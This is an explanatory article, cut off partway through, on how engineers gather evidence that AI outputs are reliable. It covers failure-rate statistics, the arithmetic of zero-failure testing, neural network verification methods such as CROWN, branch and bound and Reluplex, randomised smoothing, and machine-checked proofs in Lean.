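# Proofs, control charts and hybrid designs as evidence that AI outputs are reliable

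## What it takes to show that an AI output is reliable

Anyone who acts on an AI system's output needs some reason to believe it is good enough. Three engineering traditions offer such reasons. Formal verification, a branch of computer science, uses mathematical proof to establish that a program or a result has a stated property. Statistical process control, which began in factories, measures a process's output over time to detect signs that the process has changed. Hybrid designs combine a neural network with explicit rules or a solver, and leave the decisive step to the rules or solver, which people can check. Engineers now apply all three to language models and other neural networks. They provide different kinds of evidence, so a proof and a failure rate for the same system can both be correct without establishing the same thing.

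Suppose an insurer lets customers type questions about their home-insurance policies into its website, and a language model (a neural network trained to produce text) writes the replies. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar case, in which Air Canada's chatbot told a customer that he could claim a bereavement discount after travelling. The airline's policy ruled that out, and a tribunal in British Columbia held the airline responsible and ordered it to pay damages. *INSEva* (2025), a Chinese set of test questions for models in insurance, warns that wrong answers can lead people into bad insurance decisions, heavy losses and legal disputes.

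### What counts as a failure

In this example, the output is the reply to one question in a session with no earlier history. A specification is a statement of what an output must satisfy, precise enough for someone to prove or test whether a given reply meets it. For example, a specification could be that any excess quoted in the reply (the part of a loss that the customer pays) equals the excess in the customer's policy schedule. "The reply is helpful" is too vague to prove or test.

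A customer writes that the river has flooded her cellar and asks what her excess is for water damage. The model's answer, £350, matches the figure in her schedule, so it meets the specification. But her policy excludes river floods, so she will get nothing, and she has already hired a pump because of the answer. The specification gap is the difference between what someone formally stated and what people wanted. The insurer can narrow it by adding clauses about exclusions and deadlines to the specification. Nobody can prove that the gap has closed, because that would require comparing the specification with a complete written account of what people wanted, which nobody has.

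Safety engineers have long divided their work this way. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) distinguishes verification, which compares a system with its specification and can in principle be perfectly accurate, from validation, which checks whether the requirements would keep people safe in the real environment. Bloomfield and Rushby regard the assumptions about that environment as often the most error-prone part of the job.

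A checker is a program, person or model that compares outputs with the specification. It is sound if it never accepts an output that violates the specification, and complete if, given enough time, it settles every case it is given. A program that returned "cannot decide" for every reply would be sound but useless. Soundness is also relative to the specification, so a sound checker that tests only for excess amounts would have passed the reply about the cellar.

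The insurer also has to decide whether "please ring our office" counts as a failure. In *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, Zhao (2026) works through a similar case, a support service for billing disputes, and asks the assessor to decide in advance how to score a conversation that ends with a handover to staff or with the customer giving up. Two assessors who score these conversations differently will report different failure rates for the same service without either making a mistake.

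### A failure rate belongs to a model and its users

There is something odd about a failure rate for software at all. Software doesn't wear out. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, concede that in this sense a program is simply correct or incorrect. Their answer is that the inputs arrive unpredictably, so the errors do too. (A language model often adds randomness of its own, since many services sample each reply.)

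Reliability is the probability that a system gives acceptable outputs over a stated number of uses under stated conditions. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues, 2025) traces this meaning to the American standard definition of software reliability and counts uses in tasks instead of hours. Rabanser and colleagues use the word more broadly, to include consistency across repeated runs, robustness to disturbances, how well a system's stated confidence predicts its failures, and how much harm those failures do. The narrower definition gives a probability that an insurer can use in a budget.

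The "stated conditions" include the operational profile, which is the distribution of inputs a system receives in use. Suppose the model gets 1 in 1,000 questions about excesses wrong and 1 in 20 questions about floods. In a dry month, when 2% of questions concern floods, the overall failure rate is 0.98 × 0.001 + 0.02 × 0.05, or about 0.2%. In the week after a storm, when floods make up 40% of questions, the rate is about 2.1%, about ten times as high, even though the model has not changed.

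A benchmark score (the share of correct answers on a fixed set of test questions) is not a reliability figure, mainly because reliability depends on the mix of inputs the system receives in use. Zhao cites an evaluation in which GPT-4o scored 90.9% on one reading-comprehension set and 55.2% on another; changing only the assumed mix of the two substantially changed the reliability the assessors inferred. A fault count is not a reliability figure either, because some faults cause failures far more often than others. In a 1984 study of nine large IBM products, which Zhao also cites, about a third of the faults would each cause a failure roughly once in 5,000 years of use. Removing a hundred of those prevents 0.02 failures a year, while removing a single fault that causes a failure every five years prevents 0.2.

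### Five claims the insurer could make

The claim that sounds strongest is that a property holds for every input in a set. For example, an insurer might want to show that for every customer with a flood exclusion and every wording on a given list, the reply never states that the policy covers floods. A proof of this would cover combinations that nobody has tried, including those chosen by someone trying to get a wrong answer. A failure rate gives no such guarantee because, as Zhao points out, attackers choose their inputs in response to the defences. But the proof would not cover wordings off the list, and nobody knows how to precisely define the set of all English questions about floods.

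The much narrower claim that this one reply satisfies the specification may be more useful to the customer. If a sound checker has compared the £350 with her schedule, the figure is right, however unreliable the model that wrote it. The next reply needs its own check. Even if half the model's replies failed the check, customers would receive only correct figures, though many would be left waiting for one.

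To price the risk, the insurer wants to know that the failure rate is below a bound. In Zhao's billing example, which uses invented numbers, the operator will accept the service only if the 95% upper confidence bound on the rate of serious failures is under 2.5%. Testing gives an estimate of 1.8% and an upper bound of 2.9%, so the evidence does not support accepting the service, even though the true rate may well be acceptable. Such a bound doesn't identify which replies are wrong. It also covers only the average failure rate, which can be low even when the rate for people with flooded cellars is 1 in 20.

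Another claim is that the error rate has not changed since it was last measured. The insurer needs this because almost everything around the model can change, including the vendor's version, the instructions that precede each question, the documents the system looks up, and the customers. But stability alone does not show that a service is reliable, since one that is wrong 5% of the time every week is stable. A monitor that detects extra failures can also raise the alarm only after some of them have reached customers.

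Finally, the insurer could claim that a bad output will be caught before the customer reads it or a payment goes out. This is probably closest to what a manager means when asking whether the system is safe to use. The claim depends on the checker detecting the failures that this particular model makes, and on having an acceptable fallback, such as passing the question to a member of staff.

### Where ordinary testing runs out

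Why not just test the thing thoroughly? For modest claims, that works. For very low failure rates it runs into simple arithmetic.

Let p be the probability that one reply fails. If trials are independent, the probability that n of them all succeed is (1 − p)^n. Suppose the insurer runs n trials and sees no failures. Which values of p can it rule out? By the usual 95% convention, those for which a clean run would have had less than a 5% chance of happening. The borderline value satisfies

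(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.0, so for large n the bound is nearly 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. To claim at most one failure in a million, the insurer needs 2,995,731 trials without failure. The table assumes that customers send 2,000 questions a day and that a person needs two minutes to grade a reply.

| Failure-free trials | 95% upper bound on failure rate | Equivalent customer traffic | Grading time |
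|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | under 4 hours | 10 hours |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1.5 days | 100 hours |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 15 days | 1,000 hours |
| 3,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | about 4 years | 100,000 hours |

Requiring a failure rate of one in a million may not be excessive. A service that answers 2,000 questions a day with exactly that failure rate has about a 52% chance of giving at least one wrong answer in a year.

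These figures assume that no trial fails. With one failure, the same bound requires about 4.7 million trials. If the insurer repairs the fault, it has a new version, and the repair may have broken something else.

The argument that testing cannot establish very low failure rates goes back to two papers from 1993, both about software in aircraft and similar machines. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, used Bayesian statistics, in which evidence updates an observer's prior belief. An observer with no prior knowledge who has watched a program run for t hours without failure should give even odds that it will run for another t. To give even odds on a billion hours without failure, roughly what the requirement for civil aircraft implies, the observer must first watch the program run for a billion hours without failure. Butler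 and Finelli used classical statistics. They calculated that testing for a failure probability of one in a billion on a ten-hour flight would take an expected 1.14 million years or so with one copy of the system, or about 114 years with ten thousand.

Butler and Finelli allowed an exception for systems that receive inputs slowly in use but can be tested quickly, and a question-answering service looks similar. In their calculation, a system that receives one input a month and can be tested at a tenth of a second per input needs 16 days of testing. The insurer can send a model three million questions in parallel. But, as they also note, someone must determine whether each answer is correct, which here means about fifty working years of reading. An LLM judge (a language model that scores another system's outputs) could do the grading, but the results would then depend on the judge's accuracy.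 If it wrongly flags 1 good reply in 1,000, people have 3,000 false alarms to sort through, which is manageable. The more serious problem is a judge that misinterprets flood exclusions in the same way as the model, because it will miss those errors however many trials are run.

The assumption that trials are independent can fail just as badly. In *More Agents, More Reliable?*, Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026) tested how well three models extract official hazard statements for chemicals. They ran each model ten times on each of nine substances, and GPT-5-mini made no errors in its 90 runs. If those are 90 independent trials, the zero-failure formula gives an upper bound of 3.3% on the error rate. If repeating a substance adds no information, there are only nine trials, and the bound is 28%. Tunctürk and colleagues put the effective sample size for the whole experiment somewhere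 between 9 and 267, which leaves the true value highly uncertain. For the insurer, a thousand paraphrases of one flood question may provide little more evidence than one question. The insurer still needs to test paraphrases, because wording also affects accuracy. Zhao cites differences of up to 76 percentage points in one model's accuracy between prompt formats with the same meaning.

The trials must also come from the operational profile. The insurer needs four years to collect three million real questions, and by then the policies will have changed. Questions that a model invents to fill the gap have a different profile from real ones.

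Methods that need fewer trials replace the missing data with an assumption. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate the probability that each test question triggers a bad behaviour, and find that the largest of these probabilities grows predictably with the number of questions. They used this trend to forecast failures across up to a thousand times more queries than they had tested. Such forecasts are useful as warnings, but they hold only as long as the trend continues.

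Prior knowledge can also replace some trials. Winkler, Smith and Fryback, in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, recommend using all the available information when a test shows no failures, and warn that a deliberately cautious upper bound can backfire in later calculations. For example, an insurer that sees no wrong replies in 3,000 and budgets for 1 in 1,000 is using a worst case as a forecast. Bloomfield and Rushby show that an assessor who is already 95% confident that a system contains no faults can predict about 10n more failure-free hours after seeing n. In aviation, that confidence comes from a close understanding of the design. They consider such understanding infeasible for machine learning, at least for now, so the insurer can't rely on it to reduce the testing it needs.

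### Three ways around the arithmetic

If a proof covers every input in a set, the argument for reliability within that set doesn't depend on the number of trials or the operational profile. But as Littlewood and Strigini pointed out long ago, a proof concerns a formal description of a product and its surroundings, and that description may not match the product in use. Process control still relies on sampling and doesn't try to establish a very low failure rate. A control chart, which plots a measured quantity over time with alarm limits, can show within days that a 2% failure rate has become 6%, but it is no use for a failure that happens once a year.

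Bloomfield and Rushby favour putting simpler, conventionally engineered guards around the AI component, so that confidence in the whole system needs only weak assumptions about the model. If the model errs once in 1,000 replies and the guard misses one in 1,000 of those errors, one bad reply in a million gets through. Checking the model's error rate takes 3,000 replies, but checking the guard's miss rate takes 3,000 genuine model errors, and collecting those takes about three million replies. The guard therefore reduces the testing needed only when the insurer has some other ground for trusting it, such as a design simple enough for someone to prove it sound.

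## How a proof about a neural network is computed

A range of numbers is easy to define exactly, unlike the set of all flood questions. Most work on proving properties of neural networks therefore concerns networks whose inputs are measurements, such as sensor readings or pixel brightnesses.

### The verification problem

A neural network computes a function f that turns one list of numbers, x, into another, f(x). It works in layers. Each node multiplies the values from the previous layer by fixed weights, adds the products and a constant (the bias), and usually applies a simple nonlinear function to the total. The most common choice is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which keeps a positive number and replaces a negative one with zero: ReLU(z) = max(0, z). A ReLU is active when z is positive and inactive when z is negative. In either state its graph is a straight line, and most of the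 methods below depend on that.

A verifier is a program that takes a neural network f, a set X of inputs and a condition on the output. It tries to prove that f(x) meets the condition for every x in X, or to find a counterexample, which is an x in X for which f(x) violates the condition.

The property that researchers study most is local robustness: a network's decision stays the same for every input within a given distance of one example. For an example x₀ and a distance δ, it is

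for every x′ with ‖x′ − x₀‖∞ ≤ δ, class(x′) = class(x₀).

Here ‖x′ − x₀‖∞ is the largest change to any single number in the input, so for a photograph δ limits how much each pixel value may change. If the network picks the class with the highest score and picks c at x₀, the condition becomes f_c(x′) − f_t(x′) > 0 for every other class t. A proof of this covers infinitely many variants of one photograph but does not apply to other photographs. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) also tried to prove a global version by comparing two copies of a network on all pairs of nearby inputs, but they managed it only for small networks.

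The main test case was ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its developers had stored its advice in a table of more than 2 gigabytes, and had tried replacing the table with 45 small networks that together need less than 3 megabytes. Each network has 300 ReLUs and takes five numbers: the distance to the other aircraft, its bearing, its relative heading and the two speeds. It scores five possible pieces of advice ("clear of conflict" and a weak or strong turn to either side), and the system gives the one with the lowest score. Earlier certification work had included 1.5 million simulated encounters, but a network can still give wrong advice at a point between two simulated ones.

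One safety property concerns an aircraft that is almost dead ahead and closing:

if the distance is 1,500 to 1,800 feet, the bearing is within 0.06 radians of straight ahead, the relative heading is at least 3.10 radians, and the speeds are at least 980 feet per second (own aircraft) and 960 (the other), then "clear of conflict" does not have the lowest score.

This has the same form as the general problem. The set X is a box in five dimensions, and the output condition compares scores.

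### Intervals

A network with two ReLUs is enough to show how the main methods work. Let

y = ReLU(x + 1) − ReLU(x), for x between −1 and 1,

and write h₁ for ReLU(x + 1) and h₂ for ReLU(x). The true range is easy to find by hand. While x is negative, h₂ is zero and y = x + 1, which climbs from 0 to 1. Once x is positive, y = (x + 1) − x = 1. So y always lies in [0, 1]. Suppose the specification requires y ≥ 0.

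All the methods in this area use some form of bound propagation, which means computing, layer by layer, ranges that contain the network's values for every input in the set. The simplest form uses intervals. Since x + 1 lies between 0 and 2, so does h₁. Since x lies between −1 and 1, h₂ lies between 0 and 1. The smallest difference these intervals allow is 0 − 1 = −1 and the largest is 2 − 0 = 2, so y lies in [−1, 2].

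That bound is true but too loose to prove y ≥ 0. The value −1 would require both h₁ = 0, which happens only at x = −1, and h₂ = 1, which happens only at x = 1. Interval arithmetic misses this conflict because it does not track that h₁ and h₂ depend on the same x. In a deep network, it can lose such information at every layer, and the errors accumulate. The method is attractive because one pass takes little more computation than running the network a couple of times.

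### Straight lines around each ReLU

To keep track of the shared x, a verifier can carry formulas in x instead of bare numbers. The difficulty is that a ReLU has a bend. Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions*, handled this with a method they named CROWN, which encloses each bend between two straight lines. If the input z of a ReLU can range from a negative number l to a positive number u, then over that range

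az ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l), for any slope a between 0 and 1.

The upper line joins the two ends of the graph. If z cannot change sign within the set, the ReLU is a straight line there and needs no approximation.

In the example, h₁ equals x + 1 exactly. For h₂, with l = −1 and u = 1, the upper line is (x + 1)/2. A lower limit on y needs an upper limit on h₂, because h₂ enters with a minus sign:

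y ≥ (x + 1) − (x + 1)/2 = (x + 1)/2 ≥ 0.

This proves the property in one pass. For the upper limit on y the lower line comes in:

y ≤ (x + 1) − ax = 1 + (1 − a)x ≤ 2 − a.

Every slope gives a valid limit, but the limits differ. With a = 0 the limit is 2, no better than the limit from intervals, and with a = 1 it is 1, which is exact. An earlier method, Fast-Lin, gave the two lines the same slope, which here means a = 1/2 and a limit of 1.5. CROWN sets a = 1 when u is at least |l| and a = 0 otherwise, because this minimises the area between the lower line and the ReLU. In the example, it sets a = 1 and finds the true range.

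That result was luck, though. If x ranges only from −1 to 0.9, then u is smaller than |l|, so the rule picks a = 0 and the upper limit comes out at 1.9. A slope of 1 would still have given exactly 1. The rule can pick the worse slope because area measures how well a line fits one ReLU, and the line that fits best may not give the tightest limit on the output.

The optimised form of the method, α-CROWN, therefore adjusts the slopes to improve the output limit directly. *Fast and Complete* (2020) introduced this kind of gradient-based tightening as part of a larger search. *Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding* (2026) sets out the steps: compute intervals for every layer, give each bent ReLU a starting slope, calculate the output limit, move all the slopes in the direction that improves it, return any slope outside [0, 1] to that range, and repeat. With x between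 −1 and 0.9, the limit is 1 + 0.9(1 − a), which falls as a grows, so the procedure raises a to 1, the largest value allowed. Each round requires a full pass through the network. An engineer can stop after any round and still have a sound result, because the slopes are valid at the end of every round.

In a deeper network, CROWN works backwards from the output. It writes the output as a linear expression in the last hidden layer, then replaces each ReLU with its upper or lower line, depending on the sign of its coefficient. This gives a linear expression in the layer before, and CROWN repeats this until only the inputs remain. The signs of the coefficients then show which corners of a box of inputs give the smallest and largest values. For m layers of n nodes, the computing time grows in proportion to m²n³. Zhang and colleagues could certify a network of over 10,000 nodes in about a minute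 on one processor core, and on large networks the distances they certified were about a fifth to a quarter longer than Fast-Lin's.

Those distances were still tiny. For a seven-layer network that classifies small colour photographs, the average certified δ was 0.0017. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, that is less than half a brightness step in an ordinary image file.

*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes several tools that use zonotopes, an alternative to lines. A zonotope is a symmetrical shape that records shared dependencies by attaching the same error term to every value that term affects. In the example, the standard zonotope for a ReLU gives [0, 1.5], the same as lines with a slope of 1/2.

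### Branch and bound

Interval and linear methods are sound but incomplete. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) calls the outcome "unknown" when the bounds are too loose to confirm a property. The property may be false, or the approximation may just have been poor. The usual way to find out is branch and bound, which splits the problem into smaller ones, bounds each, and splits again wherever the answer is still unknown.

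Even plain intervals can prove the property if the input range is split at x = 0. On the left half, h₁ lies in [0, 1] and h₂ is 0, so y lies in [0, 1]. On the right half, h₁ lies in [1, 2] and h₂ in [0, 1], so y lies in [0, 2]. Both halves satisfy y ≥ 0, and together they cover every input, so the property holds.

The upper limit is harder to tighten. Cutting the right half into k equal pieces lowers it to 1 + 1/k, so a hundred pieces are enough to prove y ≤ 1.01, but no number of pieces will prove y ≤ 1 with intervals alone. Linear formulas prove y ≤ 1 without further cuts, because on the right half h₂ is exactly x and the two x's cancel. This is why verifiers combine splitting with good bounds.

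*Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) describes splitting the input box in this way for control problems, with tens of thousands of sub-boxes processed at once on a graphics processor. This splitting works best with few inputs. A greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels has 784 inputs, and halving the range of each would produce 2^784 boxes. For images, it usually makes more sense to split on whether a ReLU is active or inactive.

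Such a split brings a complication, which the example also shows. In the branch where h₂ is inactive, y = x + 1. If the verifier maximises that over the original range it gets 2, at x = 1. But x = 1 does not belong to this branch, since h₂ is inactive only when x ≤ 0. *Beta-CROWN* (2021) puts the missing condition into the bound by means of a multiplier β, which can be any number from zero up. When x ≤ 0 the term −βx is never negative, so adding it keeps the limit valid:

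y ≤ x + 1 − βx = 1 + (1 − β)x.

With β = 1, the limit over the whole original range is 1, the correct value. Shortening the interval would have been simpler in one dimension, but for a ReLU deep inside a network, the condition z ≤ 0 describes a complicated region of the inputs that doesn't correspond to any side of the box. The multiplier includes the condition without a separate optimisation problem for every branch, so a graphics processor can bound thousands of branches in parallel. In *Beta-CROWN*'s experiments, tuning the multipliers improved results more than tuning the slopes, and tuning both was best.

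Branch and bound can be made complete for a ReLU network, meaning that with enough time it will always prove or disprove the property. Once a branch fixes the state of every ReLU, the network is linear on that branch, and solving a linear program (a problem of optimising a linear expression under linear constraints) determines whether the property holds there. The number of such branches is finite, but it can be as high as 2^n for n ReLUs.

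### Exact encodings and Reluplex

Another approach is to write the whole network as constraints and give them to a general-purpose solver. Satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solvers decide whether some assignment of values makes a logical formula true, and the formula can include arithmetic. The example needs a rule for each ReLU, such as "if x ≥ 0 then h₂ = x, otherwise h₂ = 0", plus y < 0, the negation of the desired property. If h₂ is inactive, the formula requires x + 1 < 0, which is impossible for x ≥ −1. If h₂ is active, it requires 1 < 0, which is also impossible. No assignment satisfies the formula, so the property has no counterexample and is proved.

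Mixed-integer solvers accept linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. For h₂ the encoding uses a variable b that is either 0 or 1:

h₂ ≥ 0, h₂ ≥ x, h₂ ≤ b, h₂ ≤ x + 1 − b.

Setting b = 1 forces h₂ = x, and b = 0 forces h₂ = 0. The constants come from the limits −1 and 1 on x. *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2022) notes that the encoding needs finite limits like these for every node, and that such limits generally exist only if the inputs are bounded.

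Letting b take any value between 0 and 1, instead of only 0 or 1, turns the exact encoding into the linear bounds used by the approximate methods. Adding the last two constraints then gives 2h₂ ≤ x + 1, which is CROWN's upper line. Tools also combine the two approaches. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes α,β-CROWN, the top-ranked entry, as using linear bounds with branch and bound in general, and a mixed-integer encoding with limits from α-CROWN for smaller networks.

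In 2017, general-purpose solvers handled all but small networks poorly because they had to split one ReLU after another into an active and an inactive case. Katz and colleagues built Reluplex to avoid most of these splits. It extends the simplex method, a standard procedure for linear constraints that starts from a trial assignment and repeatedly repairs variables that are outside their limits. Reluplex treats the input and output of each ReLU as two variables that may temporarily be inconsistent. It repairs an inconsistent pair by changing one variable to match the other, and splits the ReLU only after five repairs of the same pair. It also keeps tightening the limits on all variables, which settles many ReLUs without a split. Often, only about 10% of the ReLUs needed splitting.

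Reluplex answered each of eight simple queries about ACAS Xu networks in at most 93 seconds. Given four hours per query, the commercial optimiser Gurobi solved three, and two of the four SMT solvers solved none. Reluplex took far longer to check some of the ten safety properties. The times below are totals for the networks on which it reached an answer.

| Property of the ACAS Xu networks | Networks | Result | Time |
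|---|---|---|---|
| Distant, much slower aircraft: the "clear of conflict" score stays below a threshold | 45 | Proved for 41, timed out on 4 | 110 hours |
| Aircraft ahead and closing: never "clear of conflict" | 42 | Proved for all | 8 hours |
| Aircraft sufficiently far away: always "clear of conflict" | 1 | Proved | 50 hours |
| Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | 1 | Timed out | – |
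| Large vertical separation after "weak left": "clear of conflict" or "weak left" again | 1 | Counterexample | 11 hours |

The counterexample was an input on which the network disagreed with the original table, and Katz and colleagues said retraining would address it. For another property, Reluplex found counterexamples in 35 networks, but people later decided the behaviour was acceptable, so the fault was in the specification. Katz and colleagues also conceded that their program used rounded arithmetic for speed, so they could not fully guarantee its soundness.

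### Why no method is fast on every network

A cleverer algorithm probably could not do away with the long searches for all networks. Katz and colleagues argued that deciding whether a counterexample exists is NP-complete. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a computer can check a proposed "yes" quickly, meaning in a time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. The NP-complete problems are the hardest in the class, and a fast algorithm for any one of them would give a fast algorithm for all of them. Nobody has found one after decades of trying, and most computer scientists believe that none exists.

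The argument has an easy half and a hard half. For the easy half, someone who claims that a counterexample exists can state which ReLUs are active in it. What remains is a linear program, which a computer can solve quickly. (Katz and colleagues proposed stating the counterexample itself. Sälzer and Lange pointed out that nobody had shown it could be written down with few enough digits, and then showed that it could.)

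The hard half starts from 3-SAT, a famous NP-complete problem. A 3-SAT puzzle is a list of clauses such as "p or not-q or r", and the question is whether some choice of true and false satisfies them all. Let 1 stand for true and 0 for false. Then not-q is 1 − q, and the clause becomes

1 − ReLU(1 − p − (1 − q) − r),

which is 1 if any of the three parts is true and 0 if none is. A network can compute this for every clause and add up the results. Asking whether the total can reach the number of clauses is the same as asking whether the puzzle has a solution. So a verifier that was fast on every network would also be a fast way to solve 3-SAT.

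The proof has to account for fractional inputs. If every input is 0.5, every clause comes out as 1, and an impossible puzzle looks solvable. Katz and colleagues tried to keep each x close to 0 or 1 by adding the term ReLU(ε − x) + ReLU(x − 1 + ε), for a small ε, and requiring it to lie between 0 and ε. This fails because x = 0.5 gives 0, which is allowed. Requiring the term to equal ε exactly would leave only x = 0 and x = 1. Sälzer and Lange repaired the proof, so the conclusion stands, and they showed that it holds even for networks with a single hidden layer and one output.

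In the worst case, the known complete methods take time that grows exponentially with the size of the network. With 300 ReLUs there are up to 2^300 combinations of states, or about 2 × 10^90. Even with few inputs, the time can be very long. In *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*, Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025) studied the simple method of listing every region of the input space on which the network is linear. For d inputs and h hidden layers of n nodes, its time grows roughly as n^(hd). With five inputs and six layers of 50 nodes, as in ACAS Xu, that is about 10^51. They proved that no method can do essentially better on all networks, under a standard assumption about how hard satisfiability problems are.

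The hard cases do not all depend on exact coincidences among the weights that a little random noise would destroy. In *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy*, Soltanalian (2026) builds networks that encode 3-SAT puzzles with a margin between solvable and unsolvable wide enough for the answer to survive random changes to every weight. Unless a widely held assumption in complexity theory is false, no sound and complete verifier runs in expected polynomial time on every network after such noise. He does not claim that typical trained networks are hard to verify.

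The ACAS Xu networks were much easier than the worst case. For the property in the first row of the table, Reluplex needed about 1.5 million splits over 41 networks, an average of about 37,000 each. But it timed out on four other ACAS Xu networks of the same size for the same property, and the theory gives no way to predict which networks will time out. A counterexample is short, and anyone can check it by running the network, but a proof that none exists may have to cover an enormous number of cases. Most computer scientists suspect that for some networks no short proof exists.

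The number of ReLUs that can change state within X is a more useful guide to difficulty. Sälzer and Lange show that the problem can be solved in polynomial time if the number of ReLUs stays below a fixed limit. A ReLU that never changes state within X acts as a linear node, so it doesn't count toward that limit. When X is small, few ReLUs can change state. Katz and colleagues tested local robustness around one point of an ACAS Xu network, where a larger δ means a larger X. The proof took 6 seconds for δ = 0.01 and about four hours for δ = 0.1.

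### Training networks that are easier to verify

Engineers can train a network so that proofs about it are easier to compute. Ordinary training adjusts the weights to reduce the loss, a measure of error, on each example. Certified training computes limits on the network's outputs for all inputs in a box around the example, then adjusts the weights to reduce the loss at the worst output within those limits. The limits are formulas in the weights, so the usual gradient methods still apply.

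Suppose the small network must satisfy y > −0.5. It does, because y never falls below 0, but plain intervals give a lower limit of −1, which is too low to prove it. If the weight on h₂ is adjustable, so that y = h₁ − w·h₂, the interval lower limit is −w, and training to raise that limit reduces w from 1. At w = 0.4 the lower limit is −0.4, so a single interval pass proves that y > −0.5.

However, the network's output at x = 1 has changed from 1 to 1.6. If 1 was the right answer, making the network easier to verify has made it less accurate. A designer can preserve more accuracy by mixing the ordinary loss with the worst-case loss, or by training against tighter limits than intervals give, which takes more computation per step. According to Kaulen and colleagues, the verification tool CORA also trains robust networks, using zonotopes.

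Certified training raises the share of inputs for which a proof succeeds, but someone must still run a verifier on the finished network for each input that matters. Verification is not always easy after such training. The 2026 competition that Ladner and colleagues report on had a benchmark called "challenging certified training".

### Randomised smoothing

All the methods so far follow the arithmetic inside the network. Randomised smoothing uses only the network's outputs, so it works on networks too large for the other methods. However, it certifies a different classifier from the original and leaves a small chance of error.

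Start with any classifier f. The smoothed classifier g takes an input x, adds random noise to it many times over, and returns the class that f gives most often. In symbols, g(x) is the class c with the largest probability P(f(x + ε) = c), where each component of ε comes independently from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved a tight guarantee for g. If f returns class c on noisy copies of x with probability p, and p is more than one half, then g returns c at every point closer to x than

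R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. Distance here is ordinary straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes.

Moving x a distance R moves every noisy copy by R, which can change the probability of class c by only a limited amount. The probability drops most when the region where f returns c ends at a flat boundary perpendicular to the direction of movement. It then falls from p to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − R/σ), which equals one half when R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p). At any smaller distance, c keeps its majority.

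For example, if σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, the radius is 0.64, since Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28. More noise doesn't necessarily increase the radius, because it also makes f less accurate. If doubling σ to 1 brought p down to 0.7, the radius would shrink to 0.52.

Nobody knows p exactly, so a certifier runs f on many noisy copies and uses a lower confidence bound in place of p. The certificate then holds with the stated confidence. The same sampling arithmetic limited the insurer's tests, but here the trials really are independent because the computer draws the noise itself. The rule of three still limits the radius that a given number of copies can certify. With σ = 0.5, if 1,000 noisy copies all give the same class, p is at least 0.997 with 95% confidence and the radius is 1.37. If 100,000 copies all agree, the radius is still only about 2.0. At 95% confidence, as many as 1 in 20 certificates could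 be wrong, so anyone who issues thousands of them will want a much stricter level.

Cohen and colleagues used this method to build a classifier for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, with a certified accuracy of 49% at a radius of 0.5. This means that for 49% of test images, the classifier chose the correct class and provably would still choose it after any change smaller than 0.5. They reported that no other certified defence had yet been shown to be feasible on ImageNet. But a radius of 0.5 is small for a photograph. It allows a change of half the full range in one colour value of one pixel, or only about a third of a brightness step in each value if the change is spread evenly over a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels.

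The guarantee applies only to g, so an engineer who certifies g but deploys f for speed has no guarantee. Running g is slower because it means running f many times for every input. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) mentions negative results about the technique and notes that the usual form of noise certifies only round regions. Researchers have since developed versions for other shapes.

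Like the other robustness proofs, the certificate concerns only whether the class changes, not whether it is correct. *Provably Robust Adversarial Examples* (2020) shows how an attacker can use this. It takes an altered input that g misclassifies and applies the certification procedure of Cohen and colleagues to measure how far one can move from that input while g provably keeps returning the same wrong class.

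## Machine-checked proofs of single outputs

Bound propagation and branch and bound are little help with a language model that proves theorems or writes programs. The model is far larger than the networks that complete verifiers can handle, and checking a proof is not a matter of comparing two scores. But nobody has to verify the model if it can deliver each answer with a proof in a language strict enough for a small program to check every step. As with the insurer's check of a quoted excess, the model can be unreliable as long as the checker is sound.

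Mathematicians wanted such checkers before language models could write proofs. The Indian Express' *As AI solves complex maths problems, researchers ask* recounts how Tom Hales submitted a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to pack spheres. The proof combined hundreds of pages of argument with extensive computer calculations. After years of work the referees could not certify all of it, so Hales looked for a way to check it by computer. Language models have made this problem common. In Live Science's *'Proof by intimidation'*, the mathematician Terence Tao warned that AI-written arguments look convincing whether they are right or wrong.

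### From statement to kernel check

Lean is a proof assistant, a program in which people or models write statements and proofs. A small core program, the kernel, checks each step. Leonardo de Moura developed the first version of Lean at Microsoft in 2013 to prove code correct, according to the blog Computational Complexity (2026).

Programming languages sort values into types, such as whole numbers or text, and many reject a program that puts text where a number belongs. In Lean a proposition is also a type, and a proof of it is a value of that type, so checking a proof comes down to checking types. A complete example fits on one line:

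```
theorem swap (p q : Prop) (h : p ∧ q) : q ∧ p := ⟨h.2, h.1⟩
```

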